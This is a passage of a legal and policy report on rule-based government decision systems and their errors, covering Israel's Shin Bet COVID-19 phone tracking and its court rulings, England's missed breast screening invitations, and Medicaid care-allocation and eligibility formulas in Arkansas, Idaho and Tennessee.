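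A close contact was someone less than two metres away for at least 15 minutes, according to *The State of Israel Response to the COVID-19 Crisis*, an audit by the State Comptroller of Israel. As publicly described, the system applied fixed rules about distance and time and was not AI, although much about it is secret.

The location data were too coarse for a two-metre rule. Toch (2020) explains in *Eroding Trust* that the positions came from GPS and from triangulation, which estimates a phone's location from its signals to several antennas. Both methods locate each phone separately, so an error of a few metres in either position can produce a false contact. Amit contrasted this with proximity data, which measure how close two devices are. People on different floors of a building could be recorded as having met. Justice Daphne Barak-Erez mentioned people who had been close to a carrier but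 separated by a wall.

The text message attributed the finding to an "epidemiological investigation", the usual term for questioning by a human tracer. According to Toch, the message did not give the place or exact time of the contact, which made the finding hard to dispute. The Comptroller wanted the ministry to give more detail, according to The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens*. Barak-Erez later described messages that mentioned a place and an hour, so the messages may have become more specific.

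### Review only on request

Human review took place only if the recipient asked for it. The ministry texted 70,949 people in the first week after tracking resumed in July 2020, and the Shin Bet alone had identified almost all of them. Toch reports that recipients initially had no way to appeal, and that when the ministry began accepting appeals a few days later, callers overwhelmed its hotline.

A law passed later that month let recipients request a new review of the data. If the ministry refused an appeal, it had to give reasons within 24 hours of the request. The person had to stay in quarantine until the decision. Ministry staff handled most appeals themselves and sent only unusual ones back to the Shin Bet. Amit assumed that people with a good case typically spent three or four days in quarantine before winning their appeal.

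By 2 December 2020, 580,083 people (66% of those texted) had appealed, and 346,831 of them (60%) had succeeded. The ministry was therefore reviewing more than 3,700 cases a day. Checking every match in advance would have required about 5,700 reviews a day, only about 50% more.

But an official who looked at the same location data beforehand would not have seen the wall either, so someone had to ask the people involved. The State Comptroller of Israel (2020) similarly recommended that tracers use the Shin Bet's findings while questioning the infected person. Barak-Erez called human questioning a "filter" because it can exclude people who were in the area but never came close to the patient.

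This kind of prior review takes time, during which an infected contact may infect others. The government told the court that questioning began three to seven hours after a positive result and took another four to twelve hours. This delay matters, though patients had sometimes already waited three days or more for the result.

Appeals did not always correct mistaken orders. A congregation leader told All Israel News (*Abuse of power?*, 2021) that the ministry had wrongly quarantined him four times, including for times when he was home alone, and had rejected his appeals. In another case, police suspected a ministry contractor of using false messages to send an ex-girlfriend into quarantine four times. Her repeated appeals led to the case's discovery.

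### What the error figures measure

All Israel News reported that about 400,000 people had been wrongly quarantined, and attributed the figure to the High Court. The number came from Amit, who cited it at a hearing in January 2021 and explained it in his written opinion. He started with the 346,831 successful appeals. Another 297,965 people had not appealed, and he assumed that about 20% of them would have won an appeal. That added more than 50,000, for a total of roughly 400,000.

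The court as a whole made no such finding. Its president, Esther Hayut, wrote the lead opinion and cited only the approximate appeal rates. Her deputy, Hanan Melcer, referred to Amit's opinion but wrote of "tens of thousands" of people in needless quarantine. The count of successful appeals is therefore the most reliable number, but it is not an exact count of errors. Staff often had little evidence except the person's word, so they may have accepted some false accounts and rejected some true ones.

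The Deccan Herald reported that Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, estimated that at least 100,000 people had been wrongly quarantined. Her estimate is a minimum, so it does not contradict Amit's.

All these numbers concern false contacts, meaning people who had never been near a carrier as the rule defined it. Other widely quoted figures concern infection. Toch, citing the Comptroller, reports that only 3.5% to 4.7% of the people quarantined because of the Shin Bet's tracking turned out to have the virus, against 24% of those quarantined by human tracers. But someone who spent 20 minutes beside a carrier and stayed healthy was not quarantined by mistake, because quarantine applies to people who might be infected, before anyone knows whether they are.

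The Comptroller treated the two meanings as one. In Ynet News' *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'*, he cited the 3.5% figure to support his statement that many people had isolated unnecessarily. By that standard, 76% of the people quarantined by human tracers also isolated unnecessarily. The low infection rate among people found by phone tracking does suggest that many matches were false, but tracers also tend to hear about relatives and close friends, who are more likely to catch the virus. The gap was much smaller in the ministry's later figures for July to around the end of 2020, reported by the Deccan Herald. About 4.8% of the 950,000 people found by phone tracking were infected, compared with 7% of the 900,000 found by questioning.

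Based on the appeal and infection figures, roughly 395 of every 1,000 people texted appealed successfully and 48 tested positive. Most of the remaining 550 or so had probably been near a carrier, or at least never showed that they hadn't, and did not become infected.

The distinction also matters for liability. The threshold of two metres and 15 minutes was a policy choice, much like Utah's cut-off for antibody treatment, so a healthy contact who met it has little basis for complaint. But someone who was on the other side of a wall from the infected person can argue that the government misapplied its own rule.

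### The April 2020 ruling

The government first authorised the tracking in March 2020 through emergency regulations. It then relied on a clause in the law governing the Shin Bet that lets ministers, with a parliamentary committee's approval, give the agency extra tasks vital to national security.

In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, lawyers, civil rights groups and journalists challenged the government's phone tracking in the Supreme Court of Israel. On 26 April 2020, the judges ruled that the government had acted within its powers, because "national security" could cover a severe and immediate danger to the public, including an epidemic. But they held that the government would have to base the tracking on an act of parliament if it wanted to continue after 30 April.

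*The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance* (Chachko, 2020) connects this to the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far a legislature may leave basic choices to the executive. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the court also voted two to one to require a special procedure before the ministry could pass on the details of infected journalists.

The committee then extended the permission while the government considered a bill. The permission lapsed on 10 June, when infections were low, and a temporary law restarted the tracking in July. Parliament passed the full law on 20 July by 48 votes to 23. The full law allowed the government to authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time if it was convinced there was no suitable alternative.

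### The case that tracking saved lives

Ministers argued that the phone data made up for the weaknesses of human tracing. Patients forget whom they met, some refuse to say, and they can't name strangers they sat near on a bus. The tracking was also fast. "This tool saves lives," Yoav Kisch, the deputy health minister, told a parliamentary committee.

The ministry tried to calculate how many. By early December 2020, the Shin Bet alone had identified 43,572 contacts who later tested positive. The ministry assumed that each of them would otherwise have infected 0.5 other people on average, that each of those would have infected another 0.5, and so on for ten rounds:

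43,572 × (0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 43,529 infections prevented

It estimated from earlier rates of illness that this had prevented 947 severe cases and 366 deaths. The value of 0.5 was cautious in one respect, because each infected person passes the virus to more than one other when an epidemic is growing. But the calculation assumes that people obeyed the messages, and Toch cites health officials who believed about half of those in quarantine were ignoring it.

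Amit estimated that the orders caused 1.2 to 1.6 million days of mistaken quarantine. Using the ministry's estimate of deaths prevented, that is roughly 3,300 to 4,400 days per death prevented, a trade-off many people would accept during a pandemic.

Amit's better objection was that the total went back to the start of the programme, when Israel had few human tracers, probably in part because it relied on the Shin Bet. The court needed to know what tracking still added after the number of tracers had grown. By the ministry's own method, tracking prevented an estimated 14 deaths in the three weeks before mid-December. That is a substantial benefit, but a much weaker argument for tracking every patient's contacts than the total.

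The ministry had also overstated the tool's contribution. In October 2020 it told parliament that the Shin Bet alone had found about 25% of confirmed patients before their diagnosis. After the ministry corrected its method, its estimate for the two months from 8 October fell from 10.6% to 6.2%. Other official documents gave figures between 2% and 11% for various periods, and Hayut complained that changes in how the figures were presented made it hard to identify any trend.

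### The March 2021 ruling

Four civil society groups asked the Supreme Court of Israel to strike down the July law or, failing that, the government's authorisations under it. On 1 March 2021 the court left the law in place but, by six votes to one, restricted how the government could use it.

The main question was whether the tracking was proportionate, meaning that it restricted a constitutional right no more than necessary and that its benefits justified the harm. Hayut thought the law could meet this test, because it obliged ministers to consider the danger, the alternatives, the benefit and the harm to privacy each time they renewed the tracking. But she objected that they had renewed it 12 times, always for all confirmed patients, even though the number of human tracers had tripled to about 3,000 and millions of people had received a vaccine. Both the Privacy Protection Authority and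 the Shin Bet itself had recommended narrower use. The government had never said what level of infection or benefit would lead it to stop.

Hayut treated the high rate of successful appeals as further evidence that the benefit was limited. This helped the petitioners' case, but the court did not decide whether the state had wronged the people it quarantined by mistake. Hayut accepted parliament's argument that the duty to quarantine came from other legislation, which the petitioners had not challenged, and confined her constitutional analysis to privacy.

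From 14 March 2021, the government could use the tracking only for patients who did not cooperate with questioning or reported no contacts. For most patients, human questioning therefore came before any use of phone data. The government also had to set and publish measurable criteria. But the court did not require a person to review the remaining matches before orders were issued, so an uncooperative patient's neighbour could still receive a mistaken order.

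Justice Anat Baron joined the majority but would also have declared that the law had become unconstitutional, while leaving it in force temporarily. Justice Neal Hendel supported the new limit but not the order to write criteria, and thought the government could make a new decision if conditions changed.

The dissenter, Justice Noam Solberg, would have dismissed the petition. He worried that tracking only uncooperative patients would make tracking look like a punishment. He also thought a largely automatic system threatened privacy less than thousands of tracers asking personal questions, because tracers might be tempted to gossip. By that reasoning, a human check would also have intruded on privacy, although Barak-Erez answered that questioning at least leaves patients some control over what they reveal.

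### Remedy and later use

The ruling changed what the government could do in future but provided no compensation for people already confined. The petitioners had asked for the tracking to end, not for damages, which would have needed a separate claim. Someone who lost three days' wages would have had little reason to bring one alone. No compensation scheme for people wrongly quarantined appears to have followed, although Amit thought the economy had lost hundreds of thousands of working days because of the errors.

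Kisch called the decision "a crime against the health of Israeli citizens" (Lubell, 2021, *Israeli Supreme Court bans unlimited COVID-19 mobile phone tracking*). The following month, the Israel Democracy Institute (2021) described the programme as discontinued. But about a year after the Comptroller's audit, the government moved to track confirmed patients' phones again. According to Ynet News, the Comptroller objected that his audit had not found the tracking efficient enough.

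## The English breast screening invitations blamed on an algorithm

On 2 May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then the Health Secretary, told the House of Commons that a "computer algorithm failure" had disrupted breast screening in England since 2009. An estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final invitation, and between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. According to Hansard's *Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), Hunt also said that the range came from a statistical model, not from patients' records, and that doctors disagreed about how much screening helps women of that age. Two days later, Hiom warned for Cancer Research UK in *Breast screening error* (2018) that the range was an estimate, not a count of deaths.

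On 4 June, Hunt (2018) lowered both numbers, telling parliament that the problem had affected up to 174,000 women and shortened fewer than 75 lives. In December, Brine (2018) put the number of shortened lives at between zero and 34 in a ministerial statement, *Independent Breast Screening Review*.

Brine was responding to the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which Hunt had commissioned from a cancer charity's chief executive and an oncologist. They found that the computer systems had "broadly operated as they were designed to". Most of the women had missed an invitation only under a 2013 document that did not match how the programme had always worked. About 5,000 women did miss one, mainly because of manual errors and a mismatch between an algorithm and the way clinics invited women. All the software was rule-based, not AI.

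### How women got their invitations

Screening units invite women in batches, usually everyone of the right age at one GP practice. They return to each practice about every three years. Most units selected women by year of birth, not by birthday. If a practice's turn came in the year a woman turned 50, she might have her first scan at 49 and her seventh and last at 67. Another woman might start at 52 and finish at 70. Official documents gave the age range as 50 to 70, but nobody had written down whether that meant up to a woman's 70th birthday or her 71st.

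To create a batch, staff typed the practices and birth years into the National Breast Screening System (NBSS) and then again into a second program, Breast Screening Select. Only the second entry affected who was on the list, which may not have been obvious to the staff. They then checked the list by hand for problems such as duplicates before NBSS generated appointments. This was a form of prior review, but it could not show that a woman had been left off the list.

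Each month most units also ran a "failsafe" report to find women who were about to go more than 36 months without a scan, such as those who had changed GP. Staff chose the age limits for this report and had to act on the results. Some units were running late, so a woman due her last scan at 70 might turn 71 first and drop off the list.

The Independent Breast Screening Review attributed many of the 5,000 missed invitations to staff entering the wrong settings. People took part at every stage, and they caused errors as well as catching them.

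### What the AgeX algorithm added

AgeX is a trial led from Oxford University that tests whether to extend screening to women aged 47 to 49 and 71 to 73. From 2009, participating units requested invitations for all women aged 47 to 73. For each batch, an algorithm in NBSS then chose at random whether to invite the younger or the older group along with the women aged 50 to 70, and cancelled the other group's invitations.

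The algorithm used the "batch selection date" to decide which women belonged to the older group. Staff entered this date, and screening units differed in how they used it. Suppose a woman born on 15 December 1945 was due a scan on 1 December 2015, in a screening round that continued into January 2016. She was 69 and entitled to a routine scan under any definition. But if staff had entered a date in January 2016, the algorithm subtracted 70 from 2016 and took 1946 as the earliest birth year for routine screening. It put her in the trial's older group, and if the random choice selected the younger group, she got no invitation.

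This affected a small number of women. In 2009 Temenos, the company that then maintained NBSS, had queried the use of that date, and the government official in charge of the product told it to continue. In March 2017 a screening unit in the West Midlands noticed that the program was removing some women before they turned 71. Hitachi, which had taken over the contract, confirmed that the program was following its original design. Hawkes reports in *Breast cancer screening error* that Public Health England said Hitachi had called the problem a local issue, while Hitachi said it had passed on the concerns and the agency had failed to act.

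The 2009 exchange would make it difficult to blame the software maker alone, because the maker raised the question and its customer answered it. There was also early evidence that the algorithm did not cause all the missing invitations. Shoosmiths' *Breast screening failures may have affected more women than originally thought* (2018) reports that Peter Sasieni, a professor of cancer prevention, believed they went back to 2005, four years before AgeX.

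### The 2013 specification

In 2013 the government divided responsibility for screening among three organisations and wrote a service specification for clinics to follow. Under the November version, clinics were to offer women a scan within 36 months of their last one "until they reach the age of 71". A woman who had her seventh scan at 67 would therefore be due an eighth at 70.

The Independent Breast Screening Review found no sign that anyone had intended this. No minister had approved a change, nobody had altered the software, and clinics kept sending letters saying that women who would be 70 or over in three years would not automatically be invited. None of the three organisations could establish how the document had been signed off.

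When Public Health England investigated in early 2018, it treated this sentence as the policy. The AgeX researchers and one of the agency's own quality assurance leads explained that the programme had always worked by year of birth. The agency kept to the specification on the advice of its lawyers and applied it to women who had been due a scan as early as 2009. It then wrote to about 196,000 women.

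| Women who received a letter | Approximate number | Had they missed an invitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Women Public Health England later removed from its list | 74,000 | No |
| Women whose last invitation came too early for the specification to apply | 55,000 | No |
| Other women who had their last invitation in the year they turned 68 | 62,000 | Only if the specification was the policy |
| Women eligible for another scan before they turned 70 | 5,000 | Yes |

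On these figures, about 129,000 women, or 65%, received a false warning. The 55,000 figure depends on a cut-off date the reviewers chose as an illustration. Some of the women became very anxious, but English negligence law does not normally compensate anxiety unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness.

### Three linked systems and no overall owner

NBSS and Breast Screening Select relied on a third system, NHAIS, which held GP registration data in 82 separate databases. Different organisations controlled each of them:

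- Public Health England held the contract for NBSS, which Hitachi maintained.
- NHS Digital built and maintained Breast Screening Select, with Public Health England as its "product owner".
- NHS England owned NHAIS, which the company Capita operated with technical support from NHS Digital.

Responsibility for the programme itself was just as divided. The Department of Health and Social Care set policy, NHS England paid the clinics and managed their contracts, and Public Health England developed the specifications and inspected clinics against them. The Independent Breast Screening Review found many meetings and reports but no "senior responsible owner" for the whole programme. The performance targets also did not define the upper age limit, so a clinic could meet them while ignoring the specification.

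In the ArriveCAN litigation, the travellers could sue the federal government as a single defendant, whereas an English patient would have had to consider suing the department, NHS England, NHS Digital, the local hospital trust and perhaps a contractor. Each could plausibly have said its own part worked as intended.

### Fault depends on what the system was meant to do

ArriveCAN's defect was easy to recognise because the rule clearly exempted fully vaccinated travellers from quarantine. In the English case, whether the software was wrong would depend on which rule a court accepted.

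If the long-standing practice was the policy, the software carried it out, and the 62,000 women in the table lost nothing they were entitled to. They could complain only that the limit was too low, but courts are reluctant to treat such policy choices as negligence. If the specification was the policy, the clinics failed to deliver it, NHS England failed to enforce it and nobody adapted the software. A claimant might also blame whoever drafted the specification for promising something the programme could not deliver.

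The reviewers called it "a matter of debate" whether the specification had changed government policy. They doubted that it had led women to expect another scan, since most were more likely to have read their clinic's letters than the specification. But Brine told parliament that the specification "inadvertently changed the policy". His statement would help a claimant who had been due a scan after the change, because it is close to an admission of what the programme should have offered her.

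The 5,000 women missed an invitation under any interpretation, so their case does not depend on this argument. But they would still have had to find out which of several errors had affected them.

### Whether the NHS owed these women a duty

In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018) and *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that the ordinary principles of negligence apply to English public bodies. They are liable if they carelessly injure someone. Like private individuals, they usually have no duty to confer a benefit or to protect people from harm they did not cause, and a statutory power to help does not by itself create such a duty. But a duty can arise if a body has assumed responsibility for a particular person.

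The NHS could argue that it did not cause anyone's cancer and only failed to provide a benefit. The women could reply that the NHS had taken them on as patients and invited them every three years for almost two decades. One woman with breast cancer told the reviewers, "I relied on the system to call me in and to work."

*Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) would support her. A hospital receptionist gave a man with a head injury misleading information about the waiting time. He left and suffered permanent brain damage, and the Supreme Court held the trust liable. An administrative mistake can therefore breach a health service's duty to a patient. The argument is strongest for the 5,000, and weaker for the others because the NHS had written to tell women that automatic invitations would stop.

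### Why harm was so hard to prove

A claimant must also show that the missed scan harmed her. Under Hunt's original estimate, the average risk for each woman was:

135 ÷ 450,000 = 0.03%

270 ÷ 450,000 = 0.06%

Hawkes reports a similar calculation by the statistician David Spiegelhalter. The screening programme claimed to prevent one early death for every 1,400 scans. Dividing 450,000 by 1,400 gives 321 early deaths, which falls to 225 because only about 70% of the women would have attended. If these figures were right, the missed invitations almost certainly shortened some lives, but the chance that any given woman among the 450,000 was harmed was less than one in a thousand.

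A woman who sued would normally have developed cancer, so the missed scan is more likely to have shortened her life than the average woman's. Philippa Whitford, a breast surgeon and MP, told the Commons that the missing scans would have found about 2,500 cancers. Dividing Hunt's range by 2,500 gives 5% to 11%, so even a scan that found a woman's cancer probably would not have changed how long she lived. Many cancers at that age grow slowly or never become dangerous, and many others remain treatable when doctors find them later.

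Medical records could raise the probability above 50% for a particular woman. Her doctors might be able to show, from the size and type of her tumour, that a scan two years earlier would have found it while it was still curable. She would also need to show that she would have gone to the appointment, so a record of regular attendance would help. If the tumour had clearly grown too large for a smaller operation to work, a claim for having needed more invasive treatment might be easier to prove than a claim for lost years.

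Some experts doubted the estimate. Paul Pharoah, a cancer epidemiologist at Cambridge, told Hawkes that there was no evidence about the effect of missing one scan at the end of 20 years of screening. Missing it may also have spared as many as 800 women unnecessary biopsies and operations. Public Health England's later estimate was a range that started at zero, so it was no longer certain that anyone had died early.

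Hawkes argued that the government could hardly raise such doubts in its defence after years of claiming that screening saves lives. Those claims would be awkward for it in court, but the claimant would still have to prove her own case, and an average benefit across the population would not be enough to prove it.

### Claims for a lost chance

A woman who cannot prove that a scan would have saved her might still claim that she lost a chance of being saved. The House of Lords rejected this kind of claim by three votes to two in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). A GP had mistaken a cancerous lump under a man's arm for fatty tissue and negligently failed to refer him. The nine-month delay reduced his chance of survival from 42% to 25%, according to Litigation Letter's *Loss of chance in clinical negligence*.

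The reason is the standard of proof. *Loss of Chance* (Fordham, 2005) explains that a claimant whose case is more than 50% likely to be right recovers full damages, while one below 50% gets nothing. Gregg had only a 42% chance of survival even with prompt treatment, so on this test he would probably have died anyway. If prompt treatment would have given him a 60% chance, and he had died because his cancer spread during the delay, his family could have claimed in full, with no deduction for the 40% chance that he would have died regardless.

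The law firm CMS describes two arguments Gregg made to get around the rule. He argued that the delay had injured him by letting the tumour spread, and that his damages for this injury should include his reduced chance of survival. He also argued that the reduced chance was a loss in its own right. The majority kept the 50% test. Lord Hoffmann thought Parliament should decide whether to make a general change to liability for possible causes. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought the law had to provide a remedy.

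Under a different rule, a court could award damages in proportion to the lost chance. If it valued the lost years of life at £200,000, the average woman among the 450,000 would get £60 to £120, too little to be worth suing for. A woman whose cancer the scan would have found would get roughly £11,000 to £22,000. The NHS would then pay for about as much harm as it had caused overall, whereas under the present rule it might pay almost nothing. But most of the money would go to women whom the missed scan had not harmed, and the women it had harmed would get only a fraction of their losses.

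### Compensation and the 2019 response

Hunt had told the Commons that people would be eligible for compensation if an NHS failing had harmed them. Leigh Day's *Government face legal battle after nearly half a million women affected* (2018), published by a law firm that brings such claims, predicted a "potentially huge legal challenge". The Independent carried a forecast of £40 million or £50 million in compensation, along with a warning that each case would be complex. No reported judgment or announced payment appears to have followed, although the NHS may have settled some claims privately. Hunt had also apologised, but in English law an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

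The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Independent Breast Screening Review recommendations* (2019) accepted all 15 of the reviewers' recommendations. It kept the age limit from the 2013 specification, now written as 70 years and 364 days, while expert advisers considered the evidence. The government had apparently adopted this limit by mistake.

It also moved the start of the incident from 2009 to 1 April 2014, when the specification was due to take effect. This makes sense for women who had missed a scan only under the specification. But the 5,000 had missed theirs over nine years, and some must have done so before April 2014. The new date appears to leave those women out of the review of possible harm, even though every version of the policy entitled them to a scan.

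Women in the revised group who had developed cancer, or their families, could have a local review of their case and meet a doctor to discuss whether the missed scan might have mattered. The response did not include a compensation scheme. Public Health England introduced two forms of general supervision. It set the failsafe report's age limits in the software, so that local staff no longer chose them, and began monthly checks of 35 indicators.

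### Later failures

Scotland, which used different software and did not have the 2013 specification, checked its own records after Hunt's announcement. It found that 1,762 women had missed their final invitation because repeated delays had pushed them past the age limit.

In March 2024 the UK government disclosed that the NHS in England had failed to invite 1,487 women at very high risk of breast cancer for scans. The government promised them scans within three months and, according to Penningtons' *A guide to breast cancer screening claims*, asked NHS England to check nationally for other groups it had missed. The Sunday Post reports that the NHS then wrote to another 110 women who needed MRI scans because of past radiotherapy. When an MP asked whether women who had since developed cancer could get compensation, the Health Secretary, Victoria Atkins, replied that the priority was to reach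 the women and scan them, and "then we can look to the consequences". Causation may be easier to prove for these women than for those in the 2018 incident, because a missed scan is more likely to have mattered to someone at very high risk.

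## Algorithms that cut or ended Medicaid coverage in the United States

Medicaid covers people on low incomes, including many with disabilities. The federal and state governments pay for it together, and each state runs its own programme under federal rules.

People on Medicaid have a stronger legal position than the English women, who had to argue that the NHS owed them a duty. US courts treat benefits someone already receives as property, which a state cannot take away without due process of law. People on Medicaid also usually get a letter when a program's decision goes against them. Lawsuits in Arkansas and Idaho concerned software that calculated how much home care disabled people received, and one in Tennessee concerned software that determined whether people still qualified for Medicaid. All three states used fixed rules or simple formulas, not AI.

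### Arkansas replaces nurses' judgment with a formula

Arkansas pays for attendants who help disabled people at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person got. In January 2016 the state merged two home-care programmes into one called ARChoices and began setting the hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool. The algorithm used each person's answers to an assessment to place them in a group with others who supposedly needed similar amounts of care. Almost half of the people in the programme lost hours.

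A federal court ruled against the state that November, in *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, because the state's letters did not properly explain the cuts. The court ordered the department to say in plain terms why it was reducing a person's care, referring specifically to the method and to that person's health.

Seven recipients sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services in state court in January 2017, arguing that it had adopted the algorithm improperly. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours of care by an average of 43%. A judge temporarily blocked the cuts, and the state's supreme court upheld that order later in the year, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The supreme court agreed that the recipients faced irreparable harm and would probably win. It also held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. This mattered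 because the lawsuit challenged the rule used to set everyone's hours, while an internal appeal might restore only one person's hours.

On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before it started using the algorithm, which affected about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). State law required this notice, so Griffen barred the algorithm until the department had adopted it properly. Within days the department proposed an emergency rule that would have reinstated the algorithm without public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

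The obvious stopgap was to let nurses set the hours again, but the federal Medicaid agency, CMS, refused. A CMS official emailed the state that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" and that Arkansas "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. The federal government was forbidding the kind of human decision that other laws in this field require. CMS had a reasonable concern that two nurses might give the same patient different hours, but a consistent formula can still give many patients too little care.

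Griffen's ruling was about procedure, so the department could keep the algorithm if it consulted the public first, which it did over the summer. A legislative subcommittee cleared the rules in September 2018, though its chairman told disabled recipients who had testified that RUGs was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The public notice process let recipients object without giving legislators an alternative to approve.

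The department switched to a new tool, the Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA), in January 2019. A nurse from Optum, a private company, visits the person and asks a set list of questions. An algorithm uses the answers to place the person in a tier, which determines eligibility. Nurses once did this sorting by judgment. After the algorithm assigns a tier, the department allocates services in an individual care plan, and a nurse it employs sends out the plan with a notice of the decision.

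### Whether Arkansas officials could be sued personally

Three people who lost care after the change to ARIA sued the officials in charge. Ginger Elder, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor had each received 30 to 33 hours of help a week for years. The department ended Elder's care and reduced Dearmore's and Taylor's.

Medicaid rules require states to give at least ten days' warning before cutting a person's services. If the person appeals in time, the state must keep paying for the services until after a hearing. All three asked for this, but the department cut their services anyway. Elder went about two months without help, and the others went about three. The department restored their care only after they sued or a lawyer contacted it, and said it had made a mistake.

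The plaintiffs alleged that this was more than a mistake, because the department's computers were programmed to carry out a cut by the tenth day at the latest and staff did not check in time whether an appeal had arrived. They said this had happened to at least 30 people. If they are right, the problem resembles ArriveCAN's, where the software produced the harmful outcome unless a person intervened.

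The plaintiffs sued the officials in their official capacity, as stand-ins for the state, to get a court order about future conduct. They also sued them in their individual capacity, which meant the officials could have to pay damages themselves. The officials asked the court to dismiss the whole case. The trial judge refused, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld that decision in December 2022 in *Elder v. Gillespie*.

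The officials' main defence against personal liability was qualified immunity, which does not cover breaches of a clearly established right. The Eighth Circuit held that people on Medicaid have a clearly established right to adequate notice of a cut. The algorithm's novelty did not help the officials, because that right does not depend on which algorithm is used. The court saw no fundamental difference between this case and *Jacobs*, which had involved the same programme and an older algorithm. An official who replaces one formula with another therefore has to explain the new one's results just as well.

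Senior officials are not automatically liable for what their staff do, so the plaintiffs had to allege that each one personally helped to create, apply or interpret the unlawful policy. They did so by alleging that all the officials had known before January 2019 that the system was cutting people off early, and had failed to fix it.

The court decided only that the case could continue, and it had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. It did not find any official liable or award any money, and it said expressly that the officials might still prove later that they had immunity. The theory applies only to people who shaped the policy on notices and appeals. A nurse who entered the answers correctly, or a manager who bought the tool in good faith, would be much harder to sue.

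### Idaho's unexplained budget cuts

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for care at home or in the community instead of in an institution. In 2011 the state reduced many of these budgets. Some fell by as much as 42%, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, and the state refused to disclose its formula, saying it was a trade secret. The lawsuit *K.W. v. Armstrong* began in January 2012 and eventually covered everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people.

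The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the formula worked. An assessor visited the person, spoke to a relative or guardian and filled in a six-page form about needs such as feeding, mobility and nursing. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted a set amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, known as K.C., the first steps were a reduction for her age and an increase for her living situation:

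$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94

The program made further additions and subtractions to reach a final budget, which it exported directly into the letter. The assessor described the needs, and the software alone assigned them a dollar amount. K.C. could not have worked out from the total which answer had lowered her budget.

The state had based the amounts on 3,512 records of past care. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many others had ID numbers that matched nobody, or lacked crucial data, and one person's budget appeared as $24 million. The final formula rested on 733 records, or 21% of the original set. (The judge, Lynn Winmill, put the unused share at 66%, which is right only if the count starts after the first 1,300 had gone.)

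The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically valid result. Winmill was willing to assume so, but thought that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. The data also substantially underrepresented one region. Officials knew the formula needed recalibrating every year but had not done it, and they had never checked how many people got too little. They estimated that the formula gave an inadequate budget to 10% to 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people. The state pointed out that the average person spent less than their budget, but Winmill answered that this did not help the hundreds who needed more.

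Idaho once had a process called reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the software's figure, and 62% of the budgets reviewed went up. That is close to the 60% of appeals that succeeded against Israel's quarantine texts, and the same caution applies. People with unusually low budgets were probably more likely to seek a review, so the figure does not mean that 62% of all budgets were too low. It does show that reviewers were willing to overrule the software, but the state abolished the process anyway.

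Participants could still appeal, but few could manage it alone. A programme manager could raise a budget only for the person's "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined, so she relied on her own judgment. If she refused, the letter did not include a reason. The participant could then go to a hearing officer, who could send the case back but could not change the budget. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help with an appeal. When lawyers asked a manager how the department made sure that appeals got filed for people with no one to help, she said she was not aware that it did anything.

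The state also kept important evidence out of hearings. Assessors scored each person's abilities in a booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at parts of the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright. Winmill held that this violated due process, since participants could not prove an error in a booklet they were not allowed to present. A confidentiality order would have protected the publisher adequately.

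### What Idaho had to change

The courts dealt with the letters first. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected Idaho's argument that merely calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. It left in place an order restoring budgets to their earlier levels until the state could write a proper notice. Winmill rejected a third version of the notice in 2016 because an assessor could tick a box saying that she had "verified" a person's improvement without saying how.

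In the same decision, he held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. This went further than the Arkansas rulings, which concerned how Arkansas had adopted and explained its algorithm. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans to improve the formula and test it regularly, to define "health and safety", to let people use the booklet, and to find each participant a suitable helper before confirming a cut. He did not require the formula to be perfect, and he did not order the state to bring back reconsideration or to have a person set the budgets.

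According to one of its managers, the state had followed legal advice to stop testing the formula during the lawsuit. Lawyers may have feared that the results would help the other side. But the lack of testing became one of the main reasons the state lost, and it left participants with an unchecked formula for years.

The plaintiffs took four years to win their argument about the formula. Both sides settled in 2016, and the state agreed to develop a new system. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who works with both sides, to speed up the process. The state had still not put a fair system in place by November 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

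### Tennessee's eligibility system

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. Before the pandemic it handled about 100,000 annual renewals a month, plus 200,000 checks triggered by new information such as a change in income. In 2019 it moved this work to the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which Deloitte built. TEDS applied written rules and could make a decision overnight without human intervention, which neither of the two older systems could do.

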